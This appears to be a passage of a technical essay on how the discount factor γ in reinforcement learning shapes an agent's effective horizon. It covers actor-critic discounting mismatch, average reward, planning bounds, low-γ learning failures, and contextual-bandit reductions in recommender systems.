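In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) tested the omission with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on simulated walking robots. They compared standard PPO with a version that included the weight, across twelve combinations of robot and discount factor. Standard PPO did better in eight, even when they scored the policies by discounted return.

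They suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features. To test this, they gave the network two outputs. One chose the actions and was trained with the weight γᵗ. The other was trained with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ, and was not used to choose actions. This version did better than weighted PPO in all eight of those tasks and roughly matched standard PPO in five. Much of the benefit of late steps therefore seems to come from learning features.

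They then reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode, once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05. With γ = 0.9, this happens after 29 steps. These late rewards hardly affect the discounted return, but standard PPO did much worse than the weighted version in ten of the twelve tasks. This result is the more important one for someone limiting a horizon, because the γ in the critic limits how far ahead rewards count toward each action's value, but rewards from any part of an episode can still shape the policy.

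More recently, Wang and colleagues proved that exact updates without the weight still converge to the highest discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for each state and every state has some chance of being the starting state. For policies with shared parameters, they show that the error in the update direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. This result is least reassuring at low values of γ, which a designer would choose to get a short horizon.

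Adding the weight γᵗ makes late data almost useless. Thomas recommended it only when maximizing the discounted return is essential. As an alternative, he described cutting each recorded episode short with probability 1−γ after every step and then training with γ = 1, which gives the right objective but discards even more data. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a correction that depends on the state instead of the step number. According to Wang and colleagues, this is less noisy than γᵗ but requires training an additional network.

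### Should average reward replace discounting?

Naik and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using discounting in continuing tasks and maximize average reward instead. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. A neural network usually can't represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others, so the definition doesn't identify a best one. Weighting the states by how often each policy visits them makes it possible to rank the policies, but by the identity, this is equivalent to maximizing average reward.

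One can also fix the weights in advance, for example by using the distribution of starting states. This gives a well-defined discounted objective, the one whose gradient includes γᵗ. Naik and colleagues accept that fixed weights may suit some applications, but argue that starting states deserve no special treatment in a task that never returns to them. Their criticism is therefore strongest for an agent that must perform well over a long, uninterrupted lifetime.

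Such an agent could keep discounting with γ close to 1, but Naik and colleagues argue, as Denis does, that nobody knows in advance how high γ must be. They add that learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested five common algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games and found that all of them did poorly with large discount factors.

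One reason, the identity suggests, is that the critic has to learn small differences between state values on top of a large constant. In the continuing example with γ = 0.99, the state values under the policy of always going right average 40 but differ by less than 2. Reward centering reduces this problem by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Wan and colleagues found that it often improved performance considerably and made the algorithms insensitive to a constant added to all rewards. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply, so they still recommend tuning γ.

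Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, applied average-reward methods to tasks defined by formal rules about behaviour that never ends, and report better results than with discounted methods. But they note that the convergence guarantees typically require every state to be reachable from every other, which isn't the case if a robot can fall and not get up. *EVAL* (2025) suggests that average reward has been unpopular partly because few successful algorithms existed. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts a standard actor-critic method to average reward, and describes discounting as a "crutch" for researchers who really want good long-term average performance.

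That is a good reason to switch to average reward if the aim is long-term performance, but average reward has no horizon limit. Naik and colleagues criticize greedy algorithms because changing γ changes the problem the agent solves, but a designer who wants a short horizon relies on that effect.

### What to inspect in an implementation

Zhang and colleagues use separate symbols for the discount factors in the objective, the actor and the critic, and it helps to look for each factor in the code.

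- In the critic, check which γ multiplies the value of the next state. If there is no γ and the code subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, the algorithm is maximizing average reward. If it subtracts the estimate but keeps γ, this is reward centering, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a continuing task. In an episodic task, subtracting a constant can change which policy is best, because episodes can differ in length.
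- In the actor's loss, look for a factor of γᵗ, with t counted from the start of the episode. If the buffer doesn't store t or the weight itself, and batches are drawn uniformly, the weight is probably missing.
- Check how the team chooses between training runs, saved versions of the policy and settings such as γ itself. Researchers commonly use the total undiscounted reward, which compares whole policies and can favour long-term behaviour.

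Two small tests can show which objective the code optimizes. In Thomas's one-parameter problem with γ = 0.5, θ should settle near 0.01 if the actor includes the weight and near 0.5 if it doesn't. In the continuing version of the running example, also with γ = 0.5, a greedy discounted learner should go left. If full training produces a policy that goes right, the team should check whether γ reaches the critic and whether a later stage selects policies by average reward.

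## How lower discount factors change what is learned

Suppose the algorithm does optimize the discounted return, and a designer lowers γ in training but still judges the policy over a longer horizon. The score can change for two reasons. A lower γ may change which policy maximizes the discounted return, as in the running example, where left becomes the best action when γ is below about 0.841. Or the best policy may stay the same while the learner gets better or worse at finding it.

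A high γ doesn't always produce the best policy, even when the score is the plain sum of rewards. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) solved small grid tasks for many values of γ and scored each policy by its total reward over 12 steps. In one task, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large later reward, and only high values of γ do well. In another, an agent with a low γ collects a small reward and then a large one, while an agent with a high γ goes for the large reward first and runs out of time to collect the small one. In a third, wind may blow the agent into a hazard, and an intermediate γ gives the best balance between risk and detour.

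### The planning-loss bound

The second effect is easiest to analyse when an agent estimates a model of its environment from data and then plans with it. Jiang and colleagues, whose planners often did better with a smaller γ when data was scarce, also proved a bound on the loss, which Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Let γₑ be the discount factor used for scoring and γ the smaller one used for planning, with effective horizons Hₑ = 1/(1−γₑ) and H = 1/(1−γ). If rewards lie between 0 and R and the planner knows them, then with probability at least 1−δ

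loss ≤ R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2SAN/δ) / (2n) ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. N is the number of policies that are optimal at this γ for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, which falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from overfitting, or choosing a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong. It grows with the square of the planning horizon because, as Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) explain in *POMRL*, model errors accumulate along a planned path. It also grows with N, which is 1 when γ = 0 because only immediate rewards matter. N can rise to Aˢ, the number of possible policies with A actions and s states. For ten states and two actions this maximum is 1,024, but when Arumugam and colleagues sampled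 random transition probabilities, the curve they fitted to the results reached only about 20 at γ = 0.99.

If we treat N as fixed, setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives the horizon with the smallest bound:

H = ¼ √( 2n / ln(2SAN/δ) ).

The best planning horizon is therefore proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data doubles it. In the ten-state problems, with N = 20 and δ = 0.01, 10,000 samples of each action in each state give an effective horizon of about 10, or γ ≈ 0.9. The full γₑ of 0.99 becomes best only at about 900,000 samples, which agrees with Arumugam and colleagues' figure. They also say γ = 0 is best below 50,000 samples, but their printed formula gives a threshold of about 100.

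The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing γ. With 10,000 samples, it guarantees only that the loss is below about 95, when the largest possible return is 100. In practice, much less data is enough to justify a longer horizon. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment of Jiang and colleagues with 5 to 50 recorded paths of ten steps each, an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. The formula gives γ = 0 as the best choice throughout this range, but intermediate values did best in the experiment.

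Arumugam and colleagues also got this benefit with the full γ, by making the planner assume that it would act at random some fraction of the time. As with γ, an intermediate value worked best. With more data, the best amount of randomness fell and the best γ rose. Both methods help because they leave the planner fewer ways to exploit errors in its model.

Better prior knowledge raises the best γ, as more data does. When Khetarpal and colleagues mixed the true average transition probabilities of a family of related tasks into the agent's estimate for one of them, the best γ rose even though the number of samples from that task was unchanged. A team that tunes γ for performance will therefore tend to raise it as its data and models improve, so a short horizon chosen this way is not a lasting limit.

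### Discounting as a penalty on large values

A learner can benefit from a lower γ without using a model. The simplest bootstrapping method moves its estimate V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), where r is the observed reward and s′ the next state. Amit and colleagues proved that running this method with γ below γₑ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as running it with γₑ and making three changes. The rewards are multiplied by γₑ/γ, the step size by γ/γₑ, and the loss gains a penalty λV(s)² with

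λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ).

For γₑ = 0.99, λ is 0.05 when γ = 0.9, 0.49 when γ = 0.5 and 4.45 when γ = 0.1.

The penalty shrinks the estimate to a fraction γ/γₑ of its target. Multiplying the rewards by γₑ/γ cancels this for the immediate reward but not for the value of the next state. With γ = 0.5, the next state's value counts for about half as much as it would at 0.99. That value already includes the shrunken value of the state after it, so later rewards are shrunk more, and penalizing large estimates in this method is equivalent to preferring early rewards.

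Amit and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 random problems on a 16-square grid. With little data, a lower γ gave estimates closer to the true values for γₑ = 0.99, and an ordinary penalty on the squared parameters (L₂ regularization) helped about as much. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, which made a short record less representative of the whole. Even coverage matters partly because the penalty in the formula acts on a state only when the agent visits it. A lower γ therefore regularizes rarely visited states the least, although their estimates are the least reliable.

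### Agents that cannot see the full state

A shorter horizon can also reduce performance less when the agent observes only part of the state. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) split the planning loss into a bias, the loss from using a lower γ with a perfect model, and a variance, the loss from errors in the model. The bias is zero above the Blackwell discount factor, because raising γ further doesn't change the policy. For lower γ, they build on a bound on the bias from Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. This bound depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next states, and it is zero if actions don't affect them.

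Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states, then merged states so that the agent had only eight, six, four, two or one distinct observation. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states. When the agent could not tell any states apart, γ = 0 was already optimal.

They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, γ = 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some lower values of γ did better than 0.98. With heavy noise, the agent failed at every γ.

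In the random problems, the agent had no memory, acted only on its latest observation, and could not gather information to improve later choices. When an agent can gather information, partial observability may make a long horizon more valuable, and the sweeps below include such a case.

### Why a low γ can fail with a neural network

A lower γ can reduce noise, but values much lower than 0.99 often do badly when a neural network has to learn about distant rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues isolated the cause with a chain of 50 states. Each state has an action that usually moves the agent left and another that usually moves it right. The only rewards are a positive one at the left end and a negative one at the right end. Always going left is therefore optimal for every γ above zero, so the objective cannot explain why a learner fails to go left.

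The experiment used a simple linear approximation in which groups of one, two, three or five neighbouring states shared parameters. There were enough overlapping groups to represent the correct values exactly for any γ. The learner updated every state and action in turn, which ruled out poor exploration. When each state had its own parameter, the learner found the right policy at every γ. When states shared parameters, performance collapsed once γ fell below a threshold, which was higher for wider groups.

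Van Seijen and colleagues tested the common explanation that the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, becomes too small at low γ. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as large, had little effect. Adding 100 to all the action values, to test whether the size of the gap relative to the values was the problem, also had little effect.

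They propose instead that the gaps differ too much from state to state. In a simplified chain, every move succeeds and the only reward is 1 at the left end. In the state that is k moves from that end, going left is worth γᵏ⁻¹ and going right first is worth γᵏ⁺¹, so the gap is γᵏ⁻¹(1 − γ²).

| γ | Gap 1 move from the reward | Gap 49 moves from the reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 1.6 |
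| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

With γ = 0.5, a value error of 0.01 is harmless near the reward but completely hides the correct action far from it. Training usually minimizes the average squared error, which gives no special weight to the tiny errors that matter far from the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest this may be why unequal gaps between action values cause trouble, and say it needs further experiments.

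To test their account, they made the gaps more equal without changing γ or the best policy. Their method, logarithmic Q-learning, stores roughly the logarithm of each value. In the simplified chain, the gap between the logarithms is −2 ln γ at every distance, or about 1.39 for γ = 0.5. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite when a value is zero, but also limits how small a value the method can represent accurately. Averaging logarithms underestimates the value when outcomes are random, so the method does part of the averaging on the ordinary scale. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so it learns gains and losses separately. Under standard conditions, it converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning.

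This method removed the collapse at low γ on the full chain, with the same shared parameters. This is good evidence for the account, because the method changed neither the objective nor the values of γ.

The results on Atari games are more limited. van Seijen and colleagues added the logarithms to DQN, which learns action values with a deep network, and tuned both versions on six games. Ordinary DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version did best at γ = 0.96, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 and 25 steps. Setting γ to 0.1 or 0.5 did not improve the logarithmic version. The researchers suspect that other settings, which had been tuned for high discount factors, were wrong for such low ones.

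The chain example suggests that a low γ may not reliably limit a learner's horizon. With γ = 0.5 and shared parameters, the learner appears to ignore distant rewards, but a better way of storing the values restores the long-range behaviour with the same γ and rewards.

### When a few steps of lookahead are enough

The chain also shows that a low γ does not always shorten the learner's behaviour. The learner with separate parameters walked the length of the chain at every γ tested because no nearer reward competed with the one at the end. In any problem, lowering γ does not shorten the optimal behaviour as long as γ stays above the Blackwell discount factor.

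Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 deterministic environments commonly used for testing, including short versions of Atari games. They listed every state of each environment and calculated the action values of a policy that chooses at random. They then checked whether always taking the action with the highest of these values was optimal.

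| Is acting on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

It could in 104 of the 155 environments, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved within five million steps. In nearly all the others, an exhaustive search a few steps ahead was enough, with the random policy's values used at the end of the search.

The running example has this property. With γ = 1, moving right is worth 2 and moving left is worth 1 even if the agent acts at random after its first move, because the path on the right offers no further choice. The agent can therefore choose a reward five transitions away without searching beyond its first action.

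Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of difficulty, the "effective horizon", combines the number of steps the agent must search exhaustively with the number of random continuations it must sample from each end point. It is unrelated to 1/(1−γ). For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, their measure is at most 10.2. It can stay short even if all the rewards arrive at the end of an episode, because the random continuations run to the end and include them.

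The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show that a short search is compatible with behaviour that depends on distant rewards. They used γ = 1, so they do not show that a learner with a low γ would do equally well. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an older measure, which counts how many steps of rewards an agent must consider and ignores everything later. Its predictions of how much training PPO needed were typically wrong by a factor of about 100,000, compared with 31 for their own measure.

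### Sweeps over γ

Researchers usually find the best γ for a task by trying several. Samiei and colleagues trained learners that store a separate value for each state and action on three grid tasks, with effective horizons from 2 to 512 steps and also without discounting. They judged the learners by total undiscounted reward.

| Task | Effective horizons with the best results |
|---|---|
| Collect 40 items scattered over a grid | 16 to 32 steps |
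| Reach a goal while avoiding lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Collect a large reward before it disappears, then small ones in four rooms | 128 steps, with 32 to 128 close behind |

The distance between rewards also mattered. The best effective horizon was 16 steps when the 40 items lay in two tight clusters and 32 steps when they were more spread out. Reducing the number of items also favoured a higher γ. A designer therefore can't assume that a γ tuned for one layout will suit another, even within the same task. These averages come from only five or ten training runs each. In addition, γ changes both which policy is best and how well the agent learns it within the allotted episodes, and the sweeps do not separate these two effects.

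*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) provides a cleaner case because its agents know the environment's probabilities and plan with them, so nothing has to be learned. In the "Bandit" task, an agent must choose among four options, where one gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1. Before choosing, it can make observations that are correct 80% of the time and each reduce its reward by 0.5. One of the agents also receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. The table shows how this agent behaved in this task and in a medical diagnosis task, over 500 episodes for each γ.

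| γ | Bandit: observations | Bandit: correct choices | Diagnosis: observations | Diagnosis: correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.06 | 59.2% | 5.82 | 86.4% |
| 0.95 | 2.06 | 60.4% | 6.08 | 89.2% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 85.6% | 9.88 | 97.2% |
| 1.00 | 5.22 | 86.2% | 9.74 | 97.4% |

The number of observations in the Bandit task more than doubles when γ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, but barely changes from 0.90 to 0.95. The accuracy of a planner without the bonus barely changed, from 63.4% at 0.95 to 63.6% at 0.99. In a third task, with only one kind of observation, both agents were right about 99% of the time or more at every γ. The paper's main text describes performance as robust to γ, but its appendix shows that this is true only of the third task.

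The value lost by waiting is a more likely explanation for the jump than the one Cooper and Velasquez give. Delaying a reward of 10 by one step reduces its value by 0.5 at γ = 0.95, as much as the penalty for the observation itself, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99. The total loss from another observation therefore falls from about 1.0 to 0.6, which can be enough to reverse a close decision. Cooper and Velasquez say that heavier discounting makes the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations needed, but at γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps and the agent needs only about five observations.

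### Telling a changed preference from a failure to learn

If a policy ignores a late reward after γ is lowered, the designer can solve a small version of the problem exactly with the new γ. If the exact solution also ignores the reward, lowering γ has changed the optimal policy. If it doesn't, as in the 50-state chain, the learner has failed to find the optimal policy. The exact solution has to use the same objective as the code, and most policy-gradient programs omit the weight γᵗ.

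When the problem is too large to solve, the designer can increase the late reward and see whether the behaviour changes where it should. In the running example with γ = 0.5, right becomes the better action once its reward exceeds 1/0.5⁴ = 16. A learner that goes left at 15 and right at 17 has the preference that its γ implies. A learner that still goes left at 100 has probably failed to learn about the late reward. The same sign of failure appeared in the chain, where multiplying the rewards by 100 did not help.

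Another test is to keep γ and the rewards fixed while training for longer, collecting more varied data or using a larger network. None of these alters the objective, so a changed preference should persist. A failure to learn may disappear, and the system would then show long-term behaviour with the same discount factor.

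## Reducing the problem to a contextual bandit

A designer who wants only the immediate reward to count can set γ = 0 or leave later states out of the problem. The second option treats each decision as a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and researchers call the available actions "arms".

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used this formulation to choose the main story on Yahoo's front page. Each visit to the page is one round:

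1. The learner observes a context x, which describes the visitor and the available articles.
2. It chooses one article to show.
3. It observes the reward for that article, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article.
4. It updates its estimates, and the next visitor arrives.

The standard measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action in every round:

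R(T) = E[Σₜ r(xₜ, aₜ\*)] − E[Σₜ r(xₜ, aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the action chosen in round t and aₜ\* is the action with the highest expected reward in that round's context. If the best article has a click rate of 10% and the learner keeps showing one with a click rate of 8%, its regret grows by 0.02 per visit, or 20 clicks over 1,000 visits.

Regret compares actions within the contexts that occurred, so it leaves out any effect of an action on later contexts. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit as a one-step Markov decision process whose context does not depend on the agent's actions.

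### How LinUCB learns

Li and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that the expected reward of each article is a linear function of the context. For each article it stores a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. The score of an article is

score = θ̂ᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ̂ = A⁻¹b.

The first term is the estimated click rate. The second is larger when the learner has seen few similar contexts with this article, and the constant α sets how much this uncertainty counts. The learner shows the article with the highest score, observes the reward r, and updates only that article's parameters, adding xxᵀ to A and rx to b.

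Suppose the context is (1, 0) for a sports fan and (0, 1) for a politics fan, and α = 1. The learner has shown a match report to eight sports fans, four of whom clicked, and to three politics fans, none of whom clicked. For the match report, A has 9 and 4 on its diagonal and b = (4, 0). There is also a new article about an election, which the learner has not yet shown to anyone. The next four visits might go as follows.

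| Visitor | Score of match report | Score of election article | Shown | Click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics fan | 0 + √(1/4) = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Election | Yes |
| Sports fan | 4/9 + √(1/9) ≈ 0.78 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Election | No |
| Sports fan | 4/9 + √(1/9) ≈ 0.78 | 0 + √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 | Match report | Yes |
| Politics fan | 0 + √(1/4) = 0.5 | 1/2 + √(1/2) ≈ 1.21 | Election | Yes |

The learner has no data on sports fans, so on the second visit it shows the election article even though its estimated click rate for them is zero. It gives up expected clicks now to make better choices later, which an agent that maximized only the next reward would never do. A bandit algorithm can therefore trade present reward for future reward, but only to improve its knowledge, not to change the contexts it will face.

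Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on about 36 million recorded visits in which Yahoo had chosen the article at random. They kept a visit only when the algorithm chose the article that the visitor had seen. LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of a simple method that ignored the context, usually showed the most popular article and sometimes picked one at random. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles was 20.1% better than the simple method.

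This test is fair if visits are independent, as Li and colleagues assume. But the algorithm's choices could not change any later visit in the log, so the test could not detect an effect on whether people came back or what they clicked next. The contexts also included visitors' past reading on Yahoo's sites, which real recommendations can influence.

### Estimating a policy's reward from logs

Most logs come from a policy that favoured some actions over others. Inverse-propensity estimation corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the logging policy rarely chose. If π_b is the logging policy and π is the policy to be evaluated, the estimate from n logged rounds is

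V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ.

For example, suppose a site showed article A with probability 0.8 and article B with probability 0.2, over 1,000 visits.

| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Weight of each click | Estimated click rate if always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 80 × 1.25 / 1,000 = 0.10 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 30 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.15 |

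A has more clicks in the log, but B is the better article. The estimate is unbiased if the logging probabilities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of choosing every action the new policy might choose. It is noisy when those probabilities are small, since a click on an article shown with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. Engineers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but adds bias. Another remedy, the doubly robust estimator, starts with a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Its estimate is unbiased if either the model or the logging probabilities are accurate.

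Estimating a return over several steps from logged data requires multiplying the importance weights of successive choices. If each of five choices has a weight of 5, the product is 3,125, and a few logged sequences can determine the estimate. Treating each choice as a separate bandit round avoids this multiplication but estimates only the immediate reward.

### A true bandit, γ = 0 and a bandit algorithm

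A true bandit problem, an agent with γ = 0 and a deployed bandit algorithm are easy to confuse, because in each the ranking of actions depends only on immediate rewards. The running example shows how they differ.

| Situation | Does the action affect what comes later? | How the designer treats later effects |
|---|---|---|
| True bandit | No | There are none to count |
| γ = 0 in a problem with several steps | Yes | Includes them in the model but gives them no weight |
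| Bandit algorithm in a problem with several steps | Yes | Assumes that they don't exist |

The example becomes a true bandit if the episode ends after the first transition, whichever action the agent takes. Going left then earns 1 and going right earns 0, so left is best for every γ. In the original problem, an agent with γ = 0 also goes left, but it misses the reward of 2. LinUCB also learns to go left in s₀, because it records a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right.

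Because the bandit assumption is false in the original problem, measures that rely on it can mislead. In the continuing version of the example, always going left has zero regret, since left has the higher immediate reward in s₀ and the agent has no choice anywhere else. Always going right adds 1 to the regret on each visit to s₀, yet it earns twice as much reward per step. Inverse-propensity weights don't correct this, because even if a log includes some trips to the right, the reward of 2 is recorded for the forced action in s₄, not for the decision to go right.

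The learner's choice still determines whether the agent reaches s₄, even though the learner gives that choice no credit for it. In a recommender system, s₀ might be a new listener, with left recommending a catchy song and right recommending the first episode of a series the listener would follow for months. A bandit algorithm that recommends the song affects those months without taking them into account.

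### How retraining feeds the effects back

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that learned from logs collected every few hours, including logs from other recommenders. Past recommendations affect such logs because they determine which videos have recorded outcomes and also change the users.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of the first effect, with ten items whose rewards range from 1 to 10 and a logging policy that shows the worst items most often. Without correction, the learner shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the log contains it. The middle items get the largest shares, about 14% each, and the best item gets under 5%. If each new policy produced the log for the next one, the best item would become the most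 frequent only after seven rounds of training. With inverse-propensity weights, the learner finds the best item from the original log.

Such weights cannot undo a change in the users. If watching sensational videos makes people more likely to click on them, the next log accurately records the higher click rate, and a learner trained on it recommends more of these videos. In the continuing example, once a policy always goes left, new logs contain no visits to s₁ through s₄, so a learner retrained on them has no data about the reward of 2.

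In principle, Chen and colleagues' correction should also include a ratio comparing how often the new and old policies lead to each user state. They omit this ratio and the weights for later actions because including them would make the updates too noisy. Their system optimizes for long-term reward but doesn't correct for differences in the user states the two policies produce.

Changes in users can also make a policy look better than it is. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for changing users' preferences. The table shows their scores under three sets of preferences.

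| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those that users had after the policy influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those that users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those that users would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Clicks and watch time reflect users' preferences at the time, so a score based on them corresponds to the first row, where the policy without the penalty looks better.

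Users who leave disappear from the log, which causes a similar error. Suppose one policy gets a click on 20% of visits but loses 10% of its users after each visit, while another gets a click on 15% and loses 5%. The first has the higher click rate, but its users average 10 visits and two clicks, while users under the second average 20 visits and three clicks.

### Recommenders that look beyond the next click

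According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), it is common in the industry to predict how likely a user is to briefly engage with each item and then show the item with the highest probability. Several teams have compared this approach with methods that count later engagement.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) simulated users who choose from a "slate" of three recommended documents. High-quality documents made the sessions last longer. They trained recommenders with γ = 0 and γ = 1 and tested each on 5,000 simulated users. Random recommendations earned an average return of 159.2 per session, and recommenders trained with γ = 0 earned 166.3. With the same simple method for assembling the slate, a recommender trained with γ = 1 earned 168.4, only 1.3% more than with γ = 0. With a method that builds the slate one document at a time, it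 earned 172.1, or 3.5% more than with γ = 0. The best recommender with γ = 1 earned 174.6, but it also used a better method for assembling the slate.

Ie and colleagues also ran a three-week live test on YouTube. The new version had the same network structure and inputs as the production system but estimated cumulative engagement over several days instead of immediate engagement, so the test isolates the effect of the horizon unusually well. Engagement rose consistently and significantly, though they show the size of the gain only in a graph.

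Even a short horizon can make a large difference. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 0.75, an effective horizon of four recommendations. It trained the policy on users whose behaviour was simulated with an existing model of immediate responses. A live test on 40 million users compared this policy with one that always showed the video the user was most likely to save.

| Measure | Change compared with the one-step policy |
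|---|---|
| Videos watched | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +3.69% |
| Sessions with at least 10 interactions | +4.71% |

The 3.69% gain comes from the fairest comparison, because both policies targeted saves. The policies differed in training as well as horizon, so the longer horizon may not account for the whole gain. The measures cover only behaviour within sessions, not whether users were more satisfied weeks later.

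Matveev and colleagues compared policies for recommending music using logged data alone. They trained one with γ = 0.9 to maximize the return over a session, and another to predict the tracks that users liked or played to the end. The session-level policy's estimated return was 2% higher with the doubly robust method, but only 0.2% higher with a model of users' responses. It was 10% higher with a third method, based on weights alone, but both policies' returns were then estimated at more than twice the average in the log. Matveev and colleagues attribute this gap to capped weights and imperfect estimates of the logging policy.

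In another test, each time they chose a recommendation, they generated several possible eight-track continuations and recommended the first track of the one with the highest predicted return. With this selection step, the policy trained on immediate feedback slightly outperformed the session-level policy. They used the same user model to choose the tracks and to score the results, so this isn't independent evidence that real users would be happier. For a designer limiting a horizon, however, the result means that a selection step added after training can make a policy trained on immediate rewards pursue later ones.

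A longer horizon in the objective doesn't guarantee better long-term results. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) reports experiments in which two standard reinforcement learning algorithms earned reasonable rewards in single rounds but did poorly on total reward and on how long users kept interacting.

### Scores that stand in for long-term satisfaction

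Another approach keeps the one-step choice but replaces the click with a forecast of long-term satisfaction. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) does this for podcasts on Spotify. Its system predicts how much a user will listen to a recommended show at first, how this will change the user's listening history with the show, and how much that change will strengthen a lasting habit. People often don't keep listening to the shows they are most likely to try, so using this forecast leads to different recommendations. In one live test, it raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the affected users, though their total listening time may have risen by much less.

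Each of these choices looks like a contextual bandit round, in which the system is given a user, scores the available shows and picks one. It does not plan when it chooses, but the score covers months of expected behaviour. The system's horizon therefore depends on what the score predicts as well as on how many steps the choice involves.

Some proxies come from asking users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training on questionnaire answers increased both watch time and stated satisfaction in a live test on a short-video platform. The paper presents these gains as sustained value for users, but the test lasted only seven days.

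### When the reduction is exact, tolerable or misleading

Suppose an agent in state s compares actions a and b. If r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and v\* is the value function of the best policy, the difference between the long-term values of the two actions is

[r(s, a) − r(s, b)] + γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v\*(s′).

A bandit algorithm uses only the first bracket, so the reduction is exact when the second part is zero for every pair of actions. This happens when the action does not change the probabilities of later states, in which case the best action is the same for every γ. It also happens when the process really ends after one decision, as when a designer treats a language model's whole response as one action and no further exchange follows.

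The reduction is tolerable if the second part is too small to reverse the choice of action. Its size is at most γ × D × W, where D is the most the choice of action can change the probability of any set of next states, and W is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. In the running example, the action completely determines the next state, and the second part reverses the choice once γ exceeds about 0.841.

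In recommender systems, even a small influence on users' future states can be too large to ignore in a contextual bandit. If a recommendation changes the next state of one user in 100, and the best and worst states differ by 20 future clicks, it can change expected future clicks by up to 0.2 per user. The difference in click rates between competing articles is often much smaller.

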